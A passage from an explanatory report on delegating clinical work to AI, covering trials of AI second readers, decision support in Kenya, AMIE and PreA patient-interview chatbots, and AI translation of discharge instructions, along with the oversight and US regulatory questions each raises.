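AI can also look for mistakes in decisions that clinicians have already made. In the UK's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram. ScreenTrustCAD, a study summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also sent mammograms with high AI scores to a consensus meeting, even when both radiologists had cleared them.

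The AI's answer can't anchor the first radiologists in this design, because they decide before anyone sees it. But radiologists do all their usual work plus the extra reviews, so the design can make care safer but doesn't save time.

Penda Health's AI Consult, with its green, yellow and red signals, applies the idea to ordinary consultations in Kenya. The best evidence on the tool comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

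The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, which means about 23% fewer failures with AI because failures were rare. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be anything from about 45% fewer failures to 8% more.

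The AI did improve clinicians' notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in the care they gave. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient, so even a small benefit to patients would justify the check.

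### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw figures show slightly more failures with AI, while the adjusted figure suggests fewer. This can happen when the two groups have patients from different clinics. Suppose there are two clinics, and the AI reduces failures at both:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
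| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic means, roughly, comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

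The Kenyan groups were uneven in the same way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. Such imbalances are likely because Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, and there were only 103 clinicians. Their estimates also favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very uncertain. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't show that the AI prevented treatment failures.

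The trial was also too small to settle the question. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software when most patients recover anyway.

### Good warnings that clinicians didn't follow

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, the most serious kind. They judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Yet clinicians followed all of the advice in only 195 cases, part of it in 573, and none of it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

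Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases and followed all of it in only 195, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following only part of it. For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test that the AI also recommended. A hospital that counted only the cases where clinicians ignored the advice completely would miss at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions.

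This is automation neglect on a large scale, and it may be one reason patients didn't clearly benefit. Penda had already made the advice appear automatically, but that evidently wasn't enough. Some clinicians may have known something that wasn't in the record, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test, in which case the panel judged them too harshly. This probably doesn't explain most of the 716 cases.

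Training clinicians to obey red alerts would be risky, because about one in 24 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. It may be better to follow the GEMINI study, in which other readers made the final decision when the AI disagreed with the radiologists. In Kenya, the clinician who made the original decision also decided whether the warning was right. Penda could instead send a red alert to a senior clinician whenever the first clinician doesn't fully follow it. Based on the trial's figures, the senior clinician would see about four in five red alerts, or fewer than one in four if Penda sent only those the first clinician had ignored completely.

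## Handing history-taking to an AI

Having a senior clinician check red alerts adds a person to the case, whereas handover is meant to remove work. History-taking is one of the first clinical tasks health systems have started to hand over. The patient explains what is wrong, and the doctor asks questions to narrow down the causes, decide what to examine or test, and find out what worries the patient. This is when somebody should ask the woman with the cough about her medicines.

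Taking a history can fill much of a visit, but most of it needs no equipment or physical contact, so a patient can give one from home the evening before. It also produces a written account that others can use, and doctors already rely on histories taken by nurses, students and other doctors.

History-taking is hard to separate from diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues point out that medical students often learn to connect the two, so that each answer changes the list of likely causes and the list determines the next question. An AI that takes a good history therefore has to do some of the diagnosing, and the doctor receives answers to the questions the AI selected.

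### An interview without advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. One version, g-AMIE, drafts a note for a doctor to approve later. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because this version must not give patients individual advice. A program checks each reply for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times. A separate program writes the note, setting down the facts before it works out a diagnosis and plan.

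When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system acknowledged the worry and said it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

For comparison, the actors repeated the 60 scenarios with two groups of clinicians, who worked by text under the same ban on advice. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors. The other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who treat patients with varying amounts of supervision by doctors.

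| | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Top diagnosis right | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Details invented or misremembered | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |

An AI program judged whether the top diagnosis was right, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's lists of diagnoses higher than either group's.

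The AI would probably have a smaller lead over doctors in a clinic. The doctors in the study had no training in this way of working and had to hold back advice they would normally give. One told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test so that her dose could be adjusted. This broke the rules because the supervising doctor hadn't yet approved the plan, but nobody would object to it in an ordinary visit. It is also not always clear what counts as advice. Three raters who looked for it in 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time.

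g-AMIE missed 36% of the warning symptoms, a figure that also needs careful interpretation. Each scenario listed ten symptoms that examiners thought worth asking about, and a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten. But some of the symptoms g-AMIE missed may have mattered. The AI also sometimes fails to use an answer it was given. In one case, it overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

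### What the approving doctor added

Twenty more experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them, and they could edit anything. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the AI's 60 scenarios (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43.

The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 20% of the early-career doctors' cases. The accuracy formula would predict this difference, because the AI's first drafts were better. Some of the difference could also be statistical, because a note that starts with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise. Some edits may also have been a matter of taste, since reviewers often cut the AI's explanation of its diagnosis to shorten the note, and the physicians who scored the result may have preferred the longer version.

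The reviewers consistently corrected invented details and improved the plans for follow-up, but they tended to make the choice of tests worse. In 6.7% of cases they contacted the patient directly instead of sending the AI's message. The independent physicians thought that the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The approval step therefore keeps a doctor responsible and catches some factual mistakes, but a clinic shouldn't count on it to improve the diagnosis.

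A clinic might get more from its reviewers if they spent less time rewriting and more time deciding whether the AI had interviewed the patient well enough. Seven reviewers interviewed afterwards said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. A doctor who could send the patient one question, such as "Do you take anything for blood pressure?", would add information instead of a second opinion on the same transcript.

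Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. The saving would fall to about a third if every patient whose message the reviewer refused to send then needed a full consultation. The saving over a spoken visit is probably smaller, because typing is slow. The reviewers found the work demanding, and the AI's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes.

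### Real patients, with a doctor watching

Actors follow a script and don't have the illnesses they describe. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of AMIE on patients with urgent but non-emergency appointments at a Boston primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text chat up to five days before their visit, and the analysis covered the 98 who attended. This version did tell patients which diagnoses were possible, with disclaimers, so that they could discuss them with the doctor. The clinic then sent the doctor a transcript and summary.

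A physician watched every chat live over a video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected how they behaved.

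Brodeur and colleagues report that the physician said something to the patient on three occasions, while Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. In one of the three, the physician corrected the date of an operation, which AMIE had placed in the future. In another, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out a dangerous condition, which the patient turned out not to have. In the third, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. If a doctor had read these transcripts the next morning, as in asynchronous oversight, the question about symptoms and the advice on emergency care would have come hours later.

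Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians used the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and in its top seven in 90%. But no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. In those cases, it was often the conclusion of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so the 90% partly measures agreement between AMIE and the doctors.

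Evaluators who didn't know which answers came from AMIE found its diagnoses about as good as the doctors', and its plans about as safe and appropriate. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost less. The doctors could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Its broader lists of diagnoses may have led it to suggest more tests than a doctor who had examined the patient would order.

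These results don't show that the AI saved labour, because each patient needed one physician for the whole chat and another clinician for the usual appointment. The study also had no comparison group without the AI, so it can't measure what the AI added to ordinary care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. The same limit applies to the headline of Google's October announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

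Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a controlled trial in which Google and the US healthcare provider Included Health would compare AI with standard practice in online care. The trial was still running in August 2026.

Companies that already use such chatbots have found less expensive ways to supervise them. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This is much quicker than a review the next day, but a doctor must be available whenever patients are chatting. Vedadi and colleagues designed asynchronous oversight to avoid that requirement.

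### A trial in two Chinese hospitals

In China, many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral letter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the randomised trial in which doctors showed no sign of copying the AI's reports, tested a chatbot called PreA for these patients. It interviews them on their phones, by voice or text, and writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report just before the patient comes in.

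The trial took place at two hospitals in western China in early 2025 and included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or went without it. The times are averages in minutes:

| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Patient's time with the chatbot | 3.51 | 3.48 | none |
| Specialist's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
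| Consultation | 3.14 | 3.17 | 4.41 |

Consultations were 76 seconds shorter when patients had used PreA on their own. The specialists spent about 11 more seconds reading, for a net saving of about 65 seconds per patient. Staff help made no difference to consultation time, which suggests a hospital wouldn't have to pay someone to sit with each patient.

Specialists in the trial also saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. That comparison wasn't randomised, and busier doctors may have been more willing to take part.

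The developers also trained a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from local primary care. In tests with simulated patients, this version reproduced the doctors' shortcomings, leaving out parts of the history that guidelines recommend and giving no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed. Simulations are weak evidence, but the result is a reason for caution at any hospital that plans to train an AI interviewer on its own rushed consultations.

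### What the trial left open

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) considers this trial one of the more rigorous of its kind but raises several objections.

Two of the three main results were ratings from people who knew whether PreA was involved. Patients rated how easy it was to communicate with the doctor, and specialists rated how much the report helped to coordinate care. The specialists' rating was 3.69 on a five-point scale with PreA and 1.73 without it. But the report for patients without PreA gave only their age and sex, so almost any history would have been more useful. The trial therefore can't show whether a chatbot does better than a one-page questionnaire, which would be cheaper and wouldn't add made-up details.

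Basu regards the shorter consultations as the most reliable result because the times came from hospital and platform records. But the specialists controlled how long each visit lasted, so their opinion of PreA could have affected the times too.

The chatbot also saved specialists time partly by taking more of their patients' time. Each patient spent three and a half minutes with it to save the specialist about one, and the interview and consultation together took 6.65 minutes instead of 4.41. This was probably only a small burden for these patients, because researchers recruited them in waiting rooms, where the typical wait was over half an hour. A longer interview would be a greater burden for a parent who has to find a quiet half-hour at home to complete it.

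Basu's most serious objection is that the trial didn't measure safety, such as missed diagnoses, repeat visits, harm, or how often PreA left out something important. PreA's reports contradicted the specialists' notes in at most 5.7% of cases, but for about three in ten histories the specialist had written nothing to compare. Three minutes is a very short consultation, and a specialist who stops a minute earlier because the report looks complete may miss something the patient was about to say.

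### Whether doctors ask the questions again

If a doctor repeats the whole interview, the AI has only added a step. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* didn't record which questions the specialists repeated. But a consultation without PreA took 4.41 minutes, which is too short to include a history of three and a half minutes and much else. This suggests that PreA collected more than the specialists usually had time to ask. That may be good for patients, but because some of this work was new, a hospital can't expect to save a minute of a doctor's time for every minute of AI interview.

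Doctors in Boston said their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Some checking is useful, because it gives the patient another chance to correct the record and lets the doctor ask what the AI didn't. But checking might mean anything from confirming two doubtful points to retaking the whole history, and Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure how long doctors spent on it.

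In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary, so they had to start again. Research staff had to email these documents, and a link to the medical record would probably help. Clinicians found the preparation helpful in three-quarters of the other 44 cases. But some disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice, once when the email arrived and again before the visit.

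Ideally, a doctor would repeat only the interviews that had gone badly. A clinic couldn't identify them by setting a cut-off for AMIE's confidence, because that confidence rose during the conversation whether or not the final list of diagnoses was right.

How much doctors want to read is also unclear. In *PCP-Bot*, Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients by voice, with researchers playing the patients. The researchers found it very easy to use, while physicians considered it only moderately useful. The physicians preferred the longer summaries, but these were typically only about 150 words, so this doesn't contradict the finding that g-AMIE's reviewers kept shortening its notes.

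### What the doctor doesn't hear

A transcript records that a patient said "I'm fine walking upstairs" but not that she was out of breath as she said it. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) notes that text also requires patients to describe physical symptoms in writing, which is hardest for those who struggle with reading or technology.

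Their solution is a version of AMIE that talks to patients by video. One program speaks, another plans the questions, and a third monitors the video and audio for signs such as laboured breathing. In 300 simulated consultations, physicians rated it about as highly as ten primary care doctors on history-taking, diagnosis and communication. It did better than the doctors at drawing out physical signs and guiding the actors playing patients through an examination on camera.

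Actors can imitate a limp but not a heart murmur or a yellowing eye, so the test left out many of the signs that matter most. The system also occasionally made mistakes about what the video showed. Still, the test weakens the objection that an AI interviewer has to work without seeing the patient. The doctor remains absent from the conversation, however, and learns from the system's note that a patient seemed breathless only if the AI detected this and included it in the note.

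A doctor who asks about a symptom also gets to know the patient, who may need to trust that doctor later when deciding whether to have an operation. The Boston doctors didn't feel they had lost this, and said they built rapport more quickly and spent more of the visit on counselling. But only the ten who had seen the most patients in the study gave interviews, and their appointments were presumably as long as before. If a hospital uses the saved time to book more patients, the doctor may lose the conversation without gaining any time for counselling.

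Some patients may tell a chatbot more than they would tell a clinician. Patients interviewed in Boston described the chatbot as approachable and free of the pressure they often felt with clinicians. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem rather than the reason recorded for their appointment. But fewer than half of the patients felt sure that the system would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

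### When the interviewer also gives advice

Chatbots that interview patients can easily start to advise them. AMIE gave the Boston patients possible diagnoses, while g-AMIE's designers took care to prevent it from doing so. The largest experiment on the subject suggests that it matters whether a chatbot gives patients advice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and gave them personal guidance, but it didn't write a report for the doctor. It usually warned about medicines and almost always recommended tests without reservation. Care then shifted in the direction of this advice, because either patients or their doctors changed their behavior. The share of patients who received a prescription fell by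 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

These averages include everyone who was offered the chatbot, and only 17% used it. Chen and colleagues estimate that among users, prescriptions fell by 27 percentage points and tests rose by 16. It is uncertain whether these changes were good for the patients. Some of the prescriptions they didn't get were for antibiotics, which doctors often overprescribe, but others may have been for drugs they needed.

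Doctors found these patients clearer about their symptoms but less willing to follow advice. The patients were also less satisfied with their visits, whereas PreA's patients had been more satisfied. The surveys were small and some of the estimates were imprecise. One explanation for the difference is that PreA helped both patients and doctors, while the other chatbot gave patients an opinion that their doctor hadn't seen and might contradict.

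Helping patients to prepare questions may cause less friction. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) compared a chatbot designed for visit preparation with an ordinary one among 802 US adults. Those who used the specialised chatbot felt better prepared, but the study didn't cover the visit itself. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) describes a German study in which similar preparation modestly improved satisfaction and shortened consultations. Neither study examined patients' health.

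Suggesting diagnoses raises a different problem, because a suggestion can anchor the doctor before they see the patient. The physicians who supervised the Boston chats warned about this. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 valued its suggested diagnoses and 56 valued its help with the history. A clinic could still leave the diagnosis out of the report and keep most of the benefit of handing over history-taking.

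*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a trial planned for Chinese specialty clinics. The trial would randomly assign visits to three groups: the doctor would get an AI summary of the patient's history, a summary with a diagnosis and plan, or neither. It would compare consultation times, diagnostic accuracy and how much of the AI's draft the doctors kept. The registry lists no results yet, and with about 50 visits in each group, the trial could detect only large differences in accuracy.

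Google is already testing AI on parts of care that come after history-taking. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a version of AMIE planned treatment over several visits in 100 simulated cases. Specialists judged its reasoning at least comparable to that of 21 primary care doctors. A clinic that also handed over treatment planning would need evidence about the effect on patients' health, which a simulation can't provide.

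### Patients who can't or won't use it

The Boston study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who needed emergency care. Patients also had to use the clinic's online portal and own a computer, because the live supervision didn't work on phones. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. Over half of all urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or more. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. Doctors also spend the longest taking these patients' histories, so a clinic that hands over only the easy interviews will save less time than the average suggests.

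PreA reached a wider group, and about 15% of participants had no more than a primary education. It worked on phones, accepted speech and let relatives help. Consultations became shorter at every level of education and income. But the trial excluded people with psychological disorders and anyone the researchers judged unable to talk to a chatbot.

Ordinary patients are also harder to interview than test cases. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, a study of AI symptom interviews with 13,917 people, notes that patients vary in how well they understand medical language and often give incomplete information. Many also won't take part. Uptake in the Chinese advice experiment was 17%. A clinic that offers AI interviews therefore has to leave doctors enough time to take histories from everyone else.

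Basu worries that poorer patients could deal mainly with an algorithm while richer ones continue to see a doctor. In the PreA trial, every patient still saw a specialist, and those who didn't use the chatbot arrived with no history, so it would be hard to argue that chatbot users received second-class care. The risk would grow if a hospital used the AI interview to justify fewer or shorter appointments.

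Conversely, some patients can't get the interview even if they want it. The woman with the cough might well have benefited from an interviewer that patiently asked about every medicine she took. But the Boston study accepted only people whose records listed English as their primary language, so she could not have joined if hers listed Spanish.

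## Handing translation for patients to an AI

Suppose the woman's doctor has worked out the cause of her cough, replaced lisinopril with another blood-pressure drug (losartan), and written instructions for her to take home. An AI could translate the instructions into Spanish, or rewrite them in plain English for a patient who reads English but not medical terms. The doctor can check the plain-English version by reading it, but a doctor who reads no Spanish can't check the translation, even with more care or time.

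Many hospitals have no good alternative to AI translation. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, explain that emergency staff turned to Google Translate because many hospitals had no way to get written text translated. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

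### One word in a medication instruction

Suppose a doctor prescribes losartan in 50 mg tablets and writes "Take once daily", and a program translates everything except the word "once", producing "Tome once al día". In Spanish, *once* means eleven, so a patient who followed the instructions would take eleven tablets a day, or 550 mg instead of 50 mg. A good current model is unlikely to make this mistake, but the example is useful for testing ways to check a translation.

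The most reliable check is to have a qualified translator compare the Spanish with the English and correct the Spanish. A translator would probably notice the eleven tablets. This should be easier than reviewing an AI's diagnosis, because the English original shows what the Spanish should say. But a translator can still skim a fluent draft, and may not know that a dose in the original is wrong. There may also be no translator available for a rare language in the middle of the night.

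In back-translation, a second person or program turns the Spanish back into English, and the doctor compares the result with the original. If the back-translation reads "Take eleven a day", the doctor will catch the error. But a program might mistake the Spanish word "once" (eleven) for the English word and return "Take once daily", which matches the original. Back-translation also can't show whether the Spanish is clumsy or uses a word that people from the patient's country don't know. It can also raise false alarms when the Spanish is right but the back-translation is wrong.

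The third option is to have another model translate or grade the text and to flag any disagreement. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026) compared translations of 2,450 remarks from heart and lung consultations in Taiwan. Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app, produced identical Japanese for 87% of them, but medical interpreters who rated a sample gave both tools a median of 2 out of 5 for accuracy. UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, so the tools' agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

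The patient can also help catch translation mistakes. In teach-back, a clinician asks her to explain in her own words how she will take the medicine. If she answers "eleven tablets a day", the clinician can correct the mistake before she leaves. With an AI interpreter, though, her answer passes through the same kind of software that may have caused the mistake.

### Discharge instructions in four languages

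The most informative comparison of AI with professional translators is *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025). It used 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators, who didn't know which translations were the AI's, scored the translations in 148 short sections. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

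| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions with such an error, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One error in the most harmful category replaced the nasogastric feeding tube with a "test tube" in an instruction to check that the tube was in the right place before each feed. Another left out an instruction to take rescue medicines.

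In Spanish, the AI made clinically impactful errors in eight of the 34 instructions, compared with four for the professionals, a difference that could be due to chance. In Somali, nearly every AI translation contained such an error. More than half of the professionals' Chinese translations did too, so a hospital that assumes professional translations are safe is also taking a risk.

Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation system, built only to translate. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred it to an LLM because they worried an LLM would invent content. The Somali result is a good reason not to use that tool for Somali, but it doesn't show how well an LLM would translate it.

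### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The models translated 22 documents, including cancer leaflets and vaccine information sheets, into eight languages and then back into English. A program called LaBSE scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match.

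The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have far less text online for models to learn from, scored about 0.95, the same as Spanish. That would be a big improvement, since Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than professionals did. The scores barely changed when a different model did the back-translation, so they don't seem to come from a model recognising its own phrasing.

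But nobody rated the translations for possible harm, and the score is a poor substitute. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when the researchers back-translated them, below Claude's 0.987. This is more likely because models translate more literally, which makes their work easier to reverse, than because Claude preserved the meaning better. The score for a whole leaflet would also barely change if one "once" became "eleven". On another measure, which compares each translation with a professional's, the less-resourced languages did do worse (0.84 against 0.88).

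Studies with human raters are encouraging but small. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four emergency discharge instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the Copilot and Google Translate versions but none in ChatGPT-4's. With only 12 translations from each tool, ChatGPT-4's true rate of harmful translations could be as high as about 22%. In the pilot study *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Claude Sonnet's translations were clinically acceptable, and reviewers flagged only one for further review, because of regional differences in vocabulary. The study did not compare them with human translations.

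The Vietnamese results depended heavily on the text and the raters. Wu's translator found no potentially harmful errors in translations from any of the three tools, while Martos's found clinically impactful errors in 82% of the AI-translated instructions. Wu's texts, which physicians wrote for the study, were 65 to 109 words long. Martos's Seattle instructions were up to 1,177 words long, and the raters also counted errors that might only delay care.

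There is fairly strong evidence that AI drafts in Spanish are nearly as good as professional translations. In languages like Somali, the older tool has performed poorly and there is almost no evidence on the newer ones, so a hospital has to test each language separately, using its own patient instructions.

### A late translation, or none

Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation in 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more commonly takes several days. By then the patient is at home. The fair comparison is often between an AI translation now and a better one later, and the AI is the better choice if:

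harm of waiting > (AI's error rate − professional's error rate) × harm of an error

In the Seattle figures for whole instructions, error rates differ by about 12 percentage points in Spanish and 65 in Somali. So an immediate AI translation into Spanish is worth it if going a few days without readable instructions does more than about 12% as much harm as a clinically impactful error. For Somali, waiting would have to do at least 65% as much harm. This treats all such errors as equally harmful, which they aren't, and the Spanish difference may be smaller than 12 points.

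If no professional translation will ever arrive, the AI translation has to be better than no translation, so its whole error rate counts, which is 24% in Spanish and 97% in Somali. Using the Somali version would make sense only if having no instructions were about as bad as having instructions with a clinically impactful error. That might be true if the error is an omitted warning, because the patient would have missed the warning anyway. It wouldn't be true of a wrong dose, because a patient with no instructions might ask a pharmacist.

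Patients given a page in English usually photograph it for a free app or ask a relative. A tool that the hospital has tested could easily do better than that, even if it does worse than a professional. But these studies rated texts and didn't track what happened to patients, so the harm of waiting for a professional translation is still a guess.

### The US rule on machine translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The regulation under it, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

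- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Instructions for taking losartan need to be accurate, so a translator has to review them. Her doctor's signature isn't enough unless the doctor also qualifies as a translator. A note about parking probably meets none of the three conditions. The rule is vague about texts between these extremes. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer interviewed in *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), points out that federal rules don't clearly define a "critical" conversation, so each health system decides for itself.

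The regulation also doesn't specify when the review must happen. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expects it "as soon as practicable". A hospital might read that as permission to give a patient an AI translation at discharge and send a corrected one later. But the regulation requires language help to be both accurate and timely, and a hospital whose translators take three days can't easily provide both. A correction also comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong dose.

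HHS justified the rule with a review of the research. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the review's conclusion that every study had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". HHS published the rule in May 2024, when none of the LLMs that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested existed yet. The Seattle results weaken that justification for Spanish and strongly support it for Somali, but the rule treats all languages the same.

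The 2024 regulation's translation rule was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations on 20 July 2026, but a federal court had struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions in October 2025. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those provisions, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports.

The law around the rule has weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also obliges hospitals to serve patients who speak little English. A National Health Law Program (2024) explainer, updated in December 2025, says HHS's regulations under both Title VI and Section 1557 cover unintentional as well as intentional discrimination. In 2026, HHS issued a final rule that removes unintentional discrimination from its Title VI regulations (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A hospital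 whose software works well in Spanish and badly in Somali presumably doesn't intend to harm Somali speakers, so a challenge under Title VI would now be harder. The change doesn't remove Section 1557's requirement for a human translator.

President Trump also made English the official language by executive order in 2025, and the Justice Department issued new guidance on language access. *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), from the immigrants' rights group NILC, argues that the civil rights laws still apply. It is unclear how strictly the government will enforce them.

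### How hospitals check the translations

At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where roughly 70% of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge papers. Now they paste the English into software from Jaide Health, then correct and approve the Spanish draft. Haynes reports that this takes five to ten minutes. This saves far more time than drafted messages or notes have saved doctors, probably because translating a long document takes much more work than checking one.

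In its own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, Jaide rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries "medically acceptable". If that is right, fewer than 1 in 100 of the drafts an interpreter sees are bad, and reviewers tend to stop looking carefully when bad drafts are that rare. The figure describes the drafts, so it doesn't show how many errors the interpreters missed. The hospital could find out by planting a few wrong doses in the drafts and counting how many the interpreters catch.

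Contra Costa Health, also in California, has 11 full-time interpreters, and its patients speak more than a dozen languages, including Khmu and Mayan languages. County policy requires a person to check anything clinical that an AI translates. Clinicians have limited discretion to use an unchecked translation in an emergency when no interpreter is available, for example to share laboratory results. The policy is weakest for rare languages, because the county is most likely to lack a reviewer for them and AI also tends to translate them worst.

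Software from Opalite Health, a start-up, sorts material into three levels of risk and sends the upper two to a human reviewer. Reminders and educational texts count as low risk. The sorting has to depend on a message's content rather than its type, because a routine appointment reminder might also tell the patient to stop taking a blood thinner three days beforehand.

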